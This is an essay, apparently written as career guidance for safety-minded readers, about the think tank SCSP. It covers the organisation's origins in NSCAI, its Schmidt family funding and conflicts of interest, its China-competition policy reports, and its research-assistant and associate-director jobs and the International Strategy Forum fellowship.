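# The Special Competitive Studies Project as a Way into AI Policy Careers

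## What SCSP is, where it came from and who pays for it

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, across the river from Washington. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, founded it in October 2021 and still chairs it. Its staff advise the US government on how to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence and other technologies.

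A Washington think tank employs researchers, many of them former or future officials, to study public problems and present proposals to people who can act on them. The staff publish reports, brief officials and congressional aides, and hold events for people from government and industry. They have no formal power, so their influence depends on contacts and timing about as much as on the quality of their research.

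Anyone planning a career in AI policy is likely to come across SCSP early. It hires students and recent graduates, runs a fellowship and hosts the AI+ Expo in Washington. *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* (Goldman, 2025) covers the expo as part of the industry's growing presence there. People who worry about AI risk may also come across SCSP on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them exchange career advice. A post there, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, compares SCSP's 2024 strategy document with "Situational Awareness", an essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a race to superhuman AI. The post concludes that fairly mainstream national security circles were already heading in a similar direction.

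AI safety here means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A safety-minded person chooses jobs mainly by how much they reduce such harm. Career capital means the skills, contacts, reputation and credentials that make later jobs easier to get. A first job can be worth taking for its career capital even if the work does little for safety, and most of the case for working at SCSP depends on that possibility.

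SCSP states on its *What We Do* page that it aims to make sure America can "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". This is the competition framing, the view that AI policy should be judged first by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China.

### From a commission of Congress to a private think tank

The framing is older than SCSP. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body chaired by Schmidt, and asked it how the country should develop AI and related technologies to meet its defence and security needs. Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon official, ran the staff. His *Letter from the Executive Director* describes the task from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. The commissioners' job was therefore to work out how the United States could keep its lead, not whether it should race.

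They published their final report, 756 pages long, in March 2021. Its verdict was that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025, federal spending on non-military AI research at $32 billion a year by 2026, and a new academy to train technologists for government. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, took the recommendations to two House subcommittees on 12 March. (Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defence.)

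Bajraktari's letter in the report gives a fair idea of where safety ranked among the commission's priorities. He lists three points on which nearly all of the commission's partners agreed: that AI is enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. He adds that the staff also heard, and took seriously, concerns that AI, "like any technology", could create new problems. A safety-minded reader will probably object to "like any technology", since the usual argument for AI safety is that advanced AI differs from other technologies in important ways.

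The letter also shows how well connected the staff had become. Government departments lent the commission civilian and military personnel, congressional aides worked closely with it, and its staff met hundreds of representatives of companies, universities and civil society. A temporary body normally loses these connections when it closes.

NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021, and Schmidt announced SCSP four days later, with Bajraktari as chief executive. *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) reported that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would carry on, with funding from Schmidt himself. The commission's chief of staff and its director of operations both moved into senior posts at SCSP. SCSP has a broader remit than NSCAI and also covers technologies other than AI and concerns other than national security. It answers to a board chaired by Schmidt,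 its founder, rather than to Congress, as NSCAI did.

Schmidt modelled SCSP on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which the launch press release, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), names as its inspiration. Nelson Rockefeller launched that project in 1956 under the direction of Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, who later endorsed SCSP at its launch. Rockefeller's family fund paid for the project, and panels of prominent people wrote its reports. The panel on military strategy rushed out its findings about two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Eisenhower took up many of them, including a large arms build-up, in January 1958. For a job-seeker, the precedent suggests that SCSP aims to use a few years of study, paid for by one rich family, to get proposals and some of its people into government. The precedent is also relevant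 because the Rockefeller project was short-lived, ending its studies in 1960.

### Who runs it and how the work divides

Schmidt and Bajraktari have held the top two posts since the launch. The board of advisors has four members, all with backgrounds in national security: Work; Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defence for policy; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. The group is bipartisan, which matters because a Washington think tank can lose many of its government contacts when the president changes. None of the four made their name in AI safety or AI research.

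SCSP began with six panels, modelled on Rockefeller's, covering foreign policy, intelligence, defence, economy, society, and future technology platforms. SCSP still listed them on its home page in October 2026, next to newer commissions on robotics and quantum technology. SCSP's *Associate Director of Technology Leadership (Robotics)* (2026), a job advert posted in March, instead divides the organisation into three directorates: Global Partnerships, Technology Leadership and AI Adoption. Job adverts are probably the better guide to where a new employee would work, because they describe teams with vacancies.

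One of SCSP's three directorates is named for getting AI into wider use, and none is named for safety or risk. Staff in any of the three may still work on safety questions, but there is no designated safety team to apply to.

SCSP had 30 full-time staff in late 2023. Another published count, undated but probably later, is 52. Either way, it is small enough that a junior employee can expect to know the senior people.

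### The legal form, the money and the rule on lobbying

SCSP is a private operating foundation, a US charity that gets its money mainly from one donor or family and runs its own programmes instead of mostly giving grants. At its launch, SCSP described itself as a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's main foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The fund's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, lists Bajraktari among the fund's officers and SCSP among its charitable activities.

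The Schmidt family still funds SCSP, but it is less clear which of their foundations is now its parent. Deep Tech Week's directory entry from May 2026, *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, lists the parent as a separate Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation, with the money still coming from the original fund. Pay records partly support this. According to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, a digest of the fund's tax filings, the fund paid Bajraktari $579,500 in 2022 and nothing in 2024, though he kept the title of chief executive. But it still paid SCSP's executive vice president $418,971 in 2024, so any move to the operating foundation was incomplete by then.

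SCSP's budget is only partly public. The fund put SCSP's spending at $2,046,073 for 2021, which mostly covers its first three months. Granted AI, a website that compiles foundations' tax filings for grant-seekers, gives a later figure of $13.4 million but no year. The year is probably 2022, because the same list of in-house projects includes Convergent Research, a science venture whose chief executive appears in the fund's pay records for 2021 and 2022 but not for 2023. If so, SCSP accounted for about 7% of the $186 million the fund spent that year. ProPublica's digest has no separate SCSP budget for later years, so $13.4 million is only a rough guide to SCSP's size when it was much younger.

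The fund could afford much more. It held $1.59 billion in assets at the end of 2024, the latest year on file, and received $255 million in contributions that year. A budget of $13.4 million is less than 1% of those assets.

The legal form also limits what SCSP's staff may do. An ordinary public charity, one with many donors, can spend a modest share of its budget on lobbying, but a private foundation effectively cannot. Section 4945 of the US tax code puts a 20% tax on money that a private foundation spends to influence legislation, and a far heavier one if the foundation fails to correct the matter. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation reported in its 2021 return that it had not tried to influence legislation.

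The exceptions to this restriction are wide, and they suit a think tank whose purpose is to make recommendations to the government. Staff may publish nonpartisan analysis that takes a side on a bill, provided they set out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and do not urge readers to contact their representatives. They may give technical advice when a congressional committee asks for it in writing. Talking to an agency about how it carries out existing law does not count as lobbying. In practice, SCSP employees learn to write, brief and convene, but get much less experience of openly campaigning for votes on a particular bill. Someone who wants to pass AI safety legislation would have to learn to do that elsewhere.

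### Schmidt's investments

Section 4945 restricts how the foundation uses its money, but it does not bind Schmidt himself, who has advised the government on technology for years while investing heavily in the field. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group and persistent critic, traces this overlap back to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon that Schmidt chaired from 2016 to 2020. His role in suggesting technologies and vendors there reportedly worried at least one government ethics official. NSCAI's work overlapped with his time as chair and continued after it ended. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a trade-press summary of another outlet's reporting, says that at least 57 AI companies have received money from Schmidt's venture funds or from funds in which he has a stake.

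Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt and his associates did much to shape the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, and that his investments could benefit from it. The group's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* counts a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019 among his ties to the Chinese AI industry while he was chairing NSCAI and warning Americans about that industry.

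Flournoy sat on the boards of both SCSP and America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund for strategic technologies. The Schmidts' foundation gave $3 million towards that project in 2021.

None of this shows that Schmidt slanted his advice to benefit his investments. The claim about the chip law is only that his investments "could" gain, and a man who sincerely believes that AI will decide the contest with China would both buy AI companies and tell the government to spend more on AI. His Chinese investment is harder to explain this way. Outsiders also can't tell whether conviction or financial interest led him to call for more public money for AI, which is why conflict-of-interest rules exist.

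Schmidt disclosed some of his interests in a form for the U.S. House of Representatives (2023). He declared "numerous investments", some of them held as a passive partner in funds that other people manage. He also named companies where he was a director, officer or adviser, including Rebellion Defense, which makes military software; SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology; Civis Analytics, a data firm; and Hillspire, his family office. He listed SCSP among his charities. A passive partner does not pick the companies a fund invests in, which partly answers the critics, but their criticism still applies to his posts at Rebellion Defense and SandboxAQ because SCSP recommends that the government adopt more of what such firms sell. The form dates from May 2023, and his holdings may have changed since.

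The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has a different complaint. It calls SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission, and mainly objects that the government put its effort into rolling out untested AI systems when it should have been building oversight and enforcing civil rights law. This objection doesn't depend on Schmidt's shareholdings, and it may be the more important one for a safety-minded person.

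### Working for one donor

Relying on a single rich donor has advantages for employees. They don't have to spend much of their week applying for grants, and a research assistant won't lose their job because of a bad year for fundraising. Schmidt's connections are also an asset. PYMNTS notes that Schmidt Futures, his earlier philanthropic venture, indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office, and that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called Schmidt a "helpful resource".

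The risk is that SCSP depends on Eric Schmidt's continued interest. In 2024, according to Granted AI, his family dissolved Schmidt Futures and folded its programmes into Schmidt Sciences. The "critical window" in SCSP's mission statement closes in 2030, and the family has not publicly committed to paying for the work after that. A 22-year-old who joins in 2027 should treat it as a job for two or three years.

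SCSP's chairman is also its funder, which could make disagreement harder than at a think tank with many funders, where a researcher who annoys one can hope the others will not mind. This arrangement need not lead to interference, and on most subjects a junior analyst will never find out where the limits are. But an analyst who came to think that the United States should slow down its AI development would be arguing against the organisation's premise, and would have no other donor to back them.

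## What SCSP recommends, and how much of it concerns AI safety

SCSP publishes on subjects as far apart as fusion power and espionage, but nearly all of its work rests on one argument:

1. The years from 2025 to 2030 will decide the competition between the United States and its rivals, above all China.
2. Whoever leads in a few technologies, AI first among them, will decide whether democracies or autocracies set the rules for everyone else.
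3. American companies will not secure that lead by themselves, so the government has to organise for it.
4. Washington should therefore judge its technology policy by whether it helps the country win.

The numbering is a reconstruction, but SCSP states much of the content itself. On its mission page, it sets the 2030 deadline, calls the present a "generational trial" and warns that the margin for error is shrinking.

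The window makes everything else urgent, but it is probably the weakest premise. Losing the lead in 2030 would be permanent only if something locked the winner in. That can happen with telephone networks, because replacing a supplier's equipment is slow and expensive. AI models are easier to replace, and the American lead in building them has changed quickly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025.

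A better defence of the window is that AI may soon speed up AI research, so a country slightly ahead would keep extending its lead. But if so, the safety of the systems doing the research matters a great deal, and SCSP offers much less on that subject.

### Three reports, from 2022 to 2025

SCSP made the argument at length in its first big report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). At the launch, Nadia Schadlow of the advisory board called China America's "most capable technology peer, and most threatening military rival". The United States could lose without dramatic action, according to the press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022).

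The report sets out six challenges for the middle of the decade. SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda* describes three as the foundation for the rest. The first is for the government to run a national process for finding promising breakthroughs and speeding them up. The second is to have an industrial strategy, meaning incentives and public investment for technologies the government considers strategic. The third is to regulate technology in a way that "supports innovation by accounting for risks and bolstering public confidence".

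That last recommendation is the closest to AI safety. SCSP wants the government to deal with risks because doing so helps innovation. It often does, since people avoid products they distrust. But this reasoning doesn't support safeguards that would slow innovation, which are the ones people disagree about most.

*Vision for Competitiveness* followed in May 2024, modelled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that called for a large American build-up against the Soviet Union. SCSP grouped China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors" and recommended that the United States mobilise its technology, economy and armed forces rather than withdraw from the world or carry on as before. Its proposals included easier immigration for highly skilled workers, a White House adviser on economic security and an early-warning system for biological threats. SCSP also wanted a national effort to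 reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The government would start by finding and removing whatever was holding American developers back.

*Offset-X Evolved* (2025) applies the argument to war. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's larger numbers, and Robert Work, a member of SCSP's advisory board, championed one at the Pentagon. In *The Algorithmic Edge*, an end-of-year newsletter, SCSP summarises the new version as three advantages: dense networks of sensors to gather information, AI to process it faster than the enemy can, and autonomous weapons to act on it. SCSP wants a Joint Warfare Innovation Entity inside the Pentagon, with its own budget and the power to buy equipment, so that new systems reach the forces quickly.

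A safety-minded person is likely to find this the hardest of the three reports to accept, because faster decisions and more autonomy both leave people less time to notice a system's mistakes. Elsewhere, SCSP proposes "human-machine teaming" under strict guidelines for using AI to recruit and handle spies, but guidelines alone won't settle whether a person can supervise a system bought for its speed.

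### "The Open Frontier"

SCSP's October 2026 memo *The Open Frontier* applies the argument to the current debate over open models. Developers of open models publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access, while Chinese developers give away many of their best models.

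*American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, a sponsored summary from NewsUSA, describes how the United States led in wireless research, but the Chinese company Huawei connected much of the world by offering lower prices, better financing and faster deployment. SCSP thinks China is repeating this with cheap, capable AI models, and notes that developers have already moved measurably towards them. On this view, a country wins by getting its models adopted, and openness is useful because it increases adoption.

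SCSP's remedy is to help American open models compete. It recommends wider access to computing power, capital and shared infrastructure, funding for tools that show whether a model works for a given purpose, and a collection of successful deployments for others to copy. On risk, it says the government should look at what models can do, how people use them and what results, "not simply whether their weights are public".

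A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November supports the diagnosis. It found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy and that the United States has no open alternative at the price and performance buyers want.

The rule on risk is more debatable. A weak open model may indeed be harmless and a strong closed one dangerous, but publishing the weights limits what anyone can do after discovering a problem. A company can patch or withdraw a closed model, whereas nobody can recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also strip out an open model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

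SCSP made much the same point in 2024. *Vision for Competitiveness* warned that a developer who releases a model openly can't undo the decision if serious safety concerns come up later. It also expected open models to keep trailing closed ones, because training the best models costs so much. They still trail, but by less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts recent open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. So the danger SCSP described has grown, while SCSP has become more supportive of open release.

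One reasonable defence of the change is that if capable Chinese models are already free to download, an American model of the same strength adds little danger, and American developers may be more willing than Chinese ones to test their models. This defence works only while American open models are no more capable than Chinese ones. A programme that succeeded in putting them well ahead would release abilities that nobody could download before.

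SCSP's report on distillation, published the same month, makes the position harder to defend. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. SCSP repeats allegations by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that four Chinese firms used roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts to extract at least 44.8 million exchanges from Claude. SCSP objects to the deception, since distillation is otherwise a standard technique. But an openly released American model would give those firms much of the same benefit for free. The two reports are consistent only if America releases its second-best models and protects its best, which limits how well the open ones can compete on quality.

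The distillation report is still careful with its evidence. SCSP describes Anthropic's figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and warns that a shrinking gap does not prove copying, because Chinese engineers have also made real gains.

### How the proposals reach government

Because tax rules restrict its lobbying, SCSP relies on analysis, briefings and events. Bajraktari and Martijn Rasser present a live briefing on technology and national security every Tuesday and Thursday. SCSP also offers short courses for public-sector staff with the online education company Coursera. The AI+ Expo is the largest event in a series that also includes summits on robotics, quantum technology and health. The sponsored summary of *The Open Frontier* reached people far from Washington when it ran in The Timberjay, a newspaper in northern Minnesota.

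SCSP attracted very senior speakers from early on. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave a keynote at its technology summit four days after its first report came out (Boston Global Forum, 2022). He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department sharply restricted chip exports to China. The speech shows that the White House saw SCSP's audience as the right one to hear the reasoning behind the restrictions. But it is poor evidence that SCSP shaped them, because a policy that big must have been in preparation for months.

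Commissions are the most direct route. In March 2026, SCSP launched a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, co-chaired by Bajraktari, the Republican senator Ted Budd and the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin (SCSP, 2026). Despite its official-sounding name, the commission is an SCSP project, unlike NSCAI, which Congress created. Having senators as co-chairs partly makes up for the lack of a congressional mandate. SCSP can't campaign for a bill, but senators who have endorsed a set of findings can write them into one, and Budd and Slotkin both sit on the committee that drafts the Senate's annual defence bill.

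Robotics is also a good subject for tracing what happens to a recommendation. SCSP held a robotics summit in October 2024. Abigail Kukura, its director for future technology platforms, told The Robot Report that a memo on robotics grew partly out of the summit and conversations with companies, academics, officials and investors. In the memo, published in February 2025, SCSP (2025) asked the White House to lead a National Robotics Strategy and the Pentagon to create a network of AI-enabled factories that could switch to military production in a war. The National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing followed a year later and had held a full session by April 2026 (Demaitre, 2026). On 13 October SCSP (2026) released the commission's preliminary report, which has ten findings under four strategic pillars. Its main conclusion is that the country is ahead in inventing robots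 but, on its present course, will not lead in "physical AI", meaning AI that operates machines. The final report is due in March 2027.

Two years of work have produced a summit, a memo, a commission and a preliminary report, but no law or executive order that can clearly be traced to them. A bill introduced in February 2026 to create a similar commission had not passed by that spring. This pace is slow but not unusual for Washington, and the commission has not yet made its final recommendations.

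Influence is hard to measure because many people in Washington reach the same conclusions at about the same time. The House report on Chinese models, published a few weeks after *The Open Frontier*, opens with the same comparison to Huawei and calls for an American alternative. SCSP may have influenced the report. But Huawei is the obvious comparison for anyone worried about Chinese technology, and congressional investigations usually start long before their reports come out.

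### How much of the work concerns safety

In late 2026, SCSP's home page featured ten reports from the previous two years. Two were about electric cars. None had AI safety as its subject, although *The Open Frontier* touches on it and a survey with Gallup covers American attitudes to AI. The list is a crude measure of SCSP's interest in safety and is incomplete (it omits the distillation report, for example), but it gives a fair picture of the organization's priorities.

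SCSP's most substantial work on AI regulation dates from 2023, when Congress was debating what to do about ChatGPT. That June, its staff wrote a memo on options for a federal body to govern AI. In November, SCSP and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework to help regulators identify "highly consequential" uses of AI, whether good or bad, and concentrate on those.

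This was serious work, and it would help with systems that screen job applicants or recommend medical treatment, but it helps less with the dangers that worry safety researchers most. An AI system that deceives its developers, or that can help a novice make a weapon, is dangerous before anyone has decided how to use it. Regulators would need to test the model itself, ideally before release. *The Open Frontier* goes some way towards this by including a model's capabilities among the factors that should determine how the government treats it.

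*Vision for Competitiveness* addressed the problem more directly. It recommended that the government invest in reducing the risks of misuse and of misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and coordinate with allies on both. But the same report argued that, because of the competition with China, discussion of AGI should not "predominantly focus on the risks". A safety researcher at SCSP would therefore have had a mandate to work on misalignment, but also a reason to limit how much they talked about it.

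The newsletter from the end of 2025 suggests that the balance has not shifted towards safety since. AGI comes up as something that will change intelligence analysis and as a subject for a course. The panel's predictions for 2026 include attacks on AI infrastructure and AI companions that gather secrets for foreign governments. These are real risks that come from human adversaries, though protecting AI systems from attack overlaps with safety work. None of the predictions involve an AI system acting against the people who run it.

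Schmidt has gone further than his think tank. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that tries to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists, and they warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke China.

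These are the three authors' views, not SCSP policy, and they are in tension with some of it. *Vision for Competitiveness* cited the original Manhattan Project as an example of what government, universities and companies can achieve together, and called for a collective national effort to win the race to AGI. Schmidt's paper explains why a rival might act against such an effort.

### Does talk of a race raise the risk?

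Critics of the competition framing say that it helps create the danger it describes. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, made this case early. If each side believes that the other is racing and that losing would be a disaster, each has a reason to skip slow safety tests and less reason to share what it learns about accidents. This can happen even if the original belief was wrong, because each side sees the other's preparations as proof. Winning the race would also be dangerous if the winner couldn't control the system it had built.

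In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defence for policy, disputes the claim in the Trump administration's AI action plan that whichever country comes first in AI will dominate. He argues that the United States and China are not on the same path to leadership in AI. If he is right, there may be no single moment at which one of them wins, and much less reason to take risks to be first.

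SCSP has partly absorbed this criticism. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that Western leaders are fixated on building the smartest model, when power comes from using AI across the economy, where China may be years ahead. *The Open Frontier* makes a similar point about adoption. But the Stimson Center adds that people must be able to trust the technology, and treats safety as part of how a country succeeds. SCSP still treats AI as a race, but one for users rather than for the smartest model. A race for users puts less pressure on developers to rush towards systems they can't control, but it adds pressure to make capable models cheap and hard to restrict.

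The usual reply to this is that a country far ahead of its rival can stop to test its systems, while one that is level feels it can't. Anthropic makes this argument in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, and adds that a large American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Like SCSP, it wants tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic would profit from most of these policies, but its argument could still be right.

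Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead over China at six to nine months in November 2026, and American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Six months is enough for a good deal of testing. It would also allow a pause to fix a specific fault, though perhaps not if the fix needed a new scientific idea.

The bigger difficulty is that someone has to choose to use the lead for caution. American companies also race one another, and being ahead of China doesn't slow that race. The government could step in, but advisers who judge policy by the size of the lead will tend to count every month used for caution as a month lost. SCSP could address this by saying how large a lead is enough and what the country should do with the time. Its main strategy reports are much more specific about how to get ahead than about either of these questions.

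## How people get into SCSP and where they go next

Someone early in their career who can accept SCSP's view of China has two main ways to work there. Students can apply to be research assistants, and people with a few years' experience can apply to be associate directors. SCSP also occasionally hires programmers. Its International Strategy Forum (ISF) is a part-time fellowship for people who already have careers elsewhere, so it isn't another way in.

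### Research assistants

A research assistant's work at SCSP depends on the team and may not be mainly research. *Research Assistant, Strategic Engagements*, an SCSP advert from about July 2026, is for a job helping to organise the AI+ Expo. SCSP contrasts this job with "traditional policy research". Research assistants on this team suggest speakers and panel topics, write invitations and newsletters, collect biographies and headshots, and help run the stages at the event.

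The job is full-time and in person in Arlington, from January through June 2027. It pays $22 to $26 an hour, or roughly $23,000 to $27,000 before tax for six months of 40-hour weeks. SCSP classes the post as "non-exempt", so research assistants get overtime pay, which could raise their earnings in the week of the expo.

Undergraduate and graduate students in any subject can apply. SCSP mainly wants people who write well, stay organised and know how to use large language models. The dates are probably a bigger obstacle than the qualifications, because few students can work full-time in Virginia through the spring term. The job best suits someone who can take a term off. SCSP describes it as a student role, so December graduates may want to check that they would still be eligible.

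An assistant who does this for six months will have dealt with the offices of many senior people and will know how a large Washington event is organized. They probably won't have a policy memo with their name on it, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a research job next, since employers usually ask for a writing sample.

SCSP has offered a quite different job under nearly the same title. The job advertised in *Research and Analysis Assistant* (April 2025) was open to current students, full-time or part-time, at $21 to $25 an hour. Assistants reviewed literature for senior staff, did original research on subjects such as disinformation and foreign progress in AI, and wrote up meetings with outside experts. SCSP wanted some background in computing, engineering, international relations or security, or in the study of China, Russia or Iran, and counted Mandarin, Farsi or Russian as a plus.

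For someone interested in policy, the 2025 job was clearly better, even though it paid a dollar an hour less. SCSP probably still has similar jobs, because it expected the associate directors it was hiring in mid-2026 to mentor research assistants "in their research and analysis". An applicant reading an advert should therefore first check which team is hiring.

### Associate directors and technical staff

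Junior permanent staff usually have the title associate director. SCSP's *Associate Director, Technology Leadership* role, also from about July 2026, pays $64,000 to $91,500 a year for in-person work in Arlington. Even the bottom of that range is about $10,000 more than a research assistant on the top rate would earn in a full year.

Associate directors compare countries' technological capabilities, follow new developments, and draft reports, briefing papers, talking points and opinion pieces. They also help run private roundtables and public summits, so people promoted to this role still do some event work. SCSP asks for two to five years of research experience and a bachelor's degree in science, engineering, international relations or a similar field, though it prefers a master's.

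That preference seems weak. SCSP's staff page, *Who We Are*, listed 13 associate directors in August 2026. Eight of them listed no degree above a bachelor's, and four of those eight started at SCSP as research assistants. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that working as a research assistant can substitute for a master's degree, at least at SCSP, and it costs much less.

People with technical training can enter the same way. One associate director who works on fusion has a master's in nuclear engineering, and one who works on defence studied autonomous aerospace robots. In an undated listing for a *Technical Program Associate*, SCSP asks for a degree in a subject such as computer science or physics, two to five years' experience, strong programming and some knowledge of machine learning. The associate would build models and simulations for the researchers and check the technical claims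 in SCSP's reports. The listing does not state a salary, but the benefits include health insurance, a retirement contribution, 15 company holidays, the employee's birthday off and three weeks of paid leave.

Only two people on the August page have plainly technical jobs, an AI engineer and a manager who leads SCSP's own use of generative AI. A machine learning researcher who joined would have few colleagues able to check their work, though they might also be the person everyone asks about technical questions.

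None of these four SCSP adverts requires citizenship or a clearance. Many government jobs that people might hope to reach from SCSP do, so foreign applicants should check those jobs' requirements before counting on SCSP as a first step.

### The International Strategy Forum

ISF is a fellowship, not a job, for people aged 25 to 35, and it lasts about a year. Fellows stay where they live and work, and the listed benefits are meetings, mentoring and contacts, with no mention of a salary. Schmidt founded it in 2020, and SCSP took it over in 2024.

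The International Strategy Forum fellowship is a light time commitment. Fellows attend two gatherings of three or four days each and otherwise spend up to four hours a month on the programme, according to an older set of answers from the forum. The same answers say that fellows must be citizens or residents of countries in Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or the Middle East. Read literally, this excludes Australians living in Australia.

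The 2025 fellows first met in Taipei, where they questioned Taiwan's vice president. SCSP's *The Special Competitive Studies Project Hosts The Third Annual International Strategy Forum* (2025) records 80 fellows from 40 countries, and their fields ranged from AI and biosecurity to human rights and journalism. For someone in AI policy, the main attraction is probably meeting people from other fields.

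In *Applications Now Open*, Bajraktari invited applications for the 2027 fellowship by 31 July 2026, with interviews in the following months. That round has closed. If SCSP keeps to the same calendar, applications for 2028 will open in mid-2027. Bajraktari asked for leadership potential, "recognized expertise" in a profession, commitment to the forum's values and a strong interest in building a network. The expertise requirement rules out most people just leaving university, even if they are old enough. Applications have become easier to get, though, because Bajraktari put a link in a public newsletter, whereas the forum used to distribute them through its advisers, alumni and partner organisations.

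Former ISF fellows can apply for a more substantial fellowship, Chatham House's *International Strategy Forum Academy Fellowship*. It gives them 12 months at the London foreign policy institute to work on their own project within its Digital Society Programme. Applications were closed in June 2026. Chatham House's *2025-2026 International Strategy Forum Academy Fellowship recruitment guideline topics* (2024) included how countries with different approaches to AI could agree on safety and security standards, and what institutions and verification methods "compute governance" (control over the chips that advanced AI depends on) would need. Both topics are closer to AI safety than anything in SCSP's own job adverts. But applicants have to get into ISF first and then win a second competition, so the fellowship is a poor basis for a career plan.

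### Courses and the expo's job fair

SCSP's Coursera courses are open to anyone, so finishing one proves little to an employer. The main course, *AI in National Security*, takes about five hours and requires no background. It teaches officials to use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude and to argue for AI at their agencies. By July 2026, SCSP had nine courses and 8,833 learners. The courses are an easy way to learn how SCSP thinks before an interview.

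People can also meet employers at the AI+ Expo. *Why SCSP's AI Expo 2025 Matters for the Future of National Security* (ClearanceJobs, 2025) describes a stage for career talks and a talent marketplace at the 2025 event. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, ran the marketplace, so it is probably most useful to people who already have a clearance.

### Does SCSP feed people into government?

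A junior job at SCSP would be much more attractive if it reliably led to a government one, but the staff page is little evidence that it does. The page lists many former officials, and their biographies mostly describe people who moved from government to SCSP.

The August page lists 44 staff besides Schmidt and Bajraktari. Sorted by rank and by what they did before, they look like this:

| Rank in August 2026 | Staff | Worked at NSCAI | Had another executive-branch job | Began as SCSP research assistants |
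|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice presidents and senior directors | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Directors | 11 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Associate directors | 13 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

The fourth column covers people who did not work at NSCAI. It leaves out internships, jobs with Congress, and one director who mentions working at the State Department without giving a role.

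**There is strong evidence that people move from government to SCSP.** Nearly half the staff, including every vice president and senior director, had worked for NSCAI or elsewhere in the executive branch. People do describe themselves generously in their own biographies, but they are unlikely to invent a career at an agency like the CIA. The advisers have also come from government. Jane Rhee, for example, was chief of staff at the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests abroad, from 2023 to 2025 and now advises SCSP, according to Foreign Policy for America's *Jane Rhee*.

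However, twelve of the 21 came from NSCAI, a route that ended when the commission closed in 2021. Among the other 32 staff, nine had held executive-branch jobs. That is still a lot for a small think tank, and it helps junior staff because their bosses know how agencies work and whom to call. But SCSP's most senior jobs have so far gone to people who served in government first, so an associate director who wants one may have to leave for a few years in government.

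**Promotion inside SCSP.** Six of the 44 started as research assistants, and two of those six are now directors. Three of the six mention the research assistant job in their biographies. The other three are among 29 "current and former" research assistants whom SCSP named on an older version of the page. A fourth person from that list became an associate director and has since left, so four of the 29, or about one in seven, moved into permanent jobs.

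That rate is only a rough guide, because the list of 29 omits at least four research assistants who were promoted and probably some who weren't. Some of the 29 may also have gone back to finish a degree and not wanted to stay. Still, there is decent evidence that research assistants do get promoted and that they can be promoted without much other experience. The three who mention the research assistant job in their biographies list no earlier full-time work.

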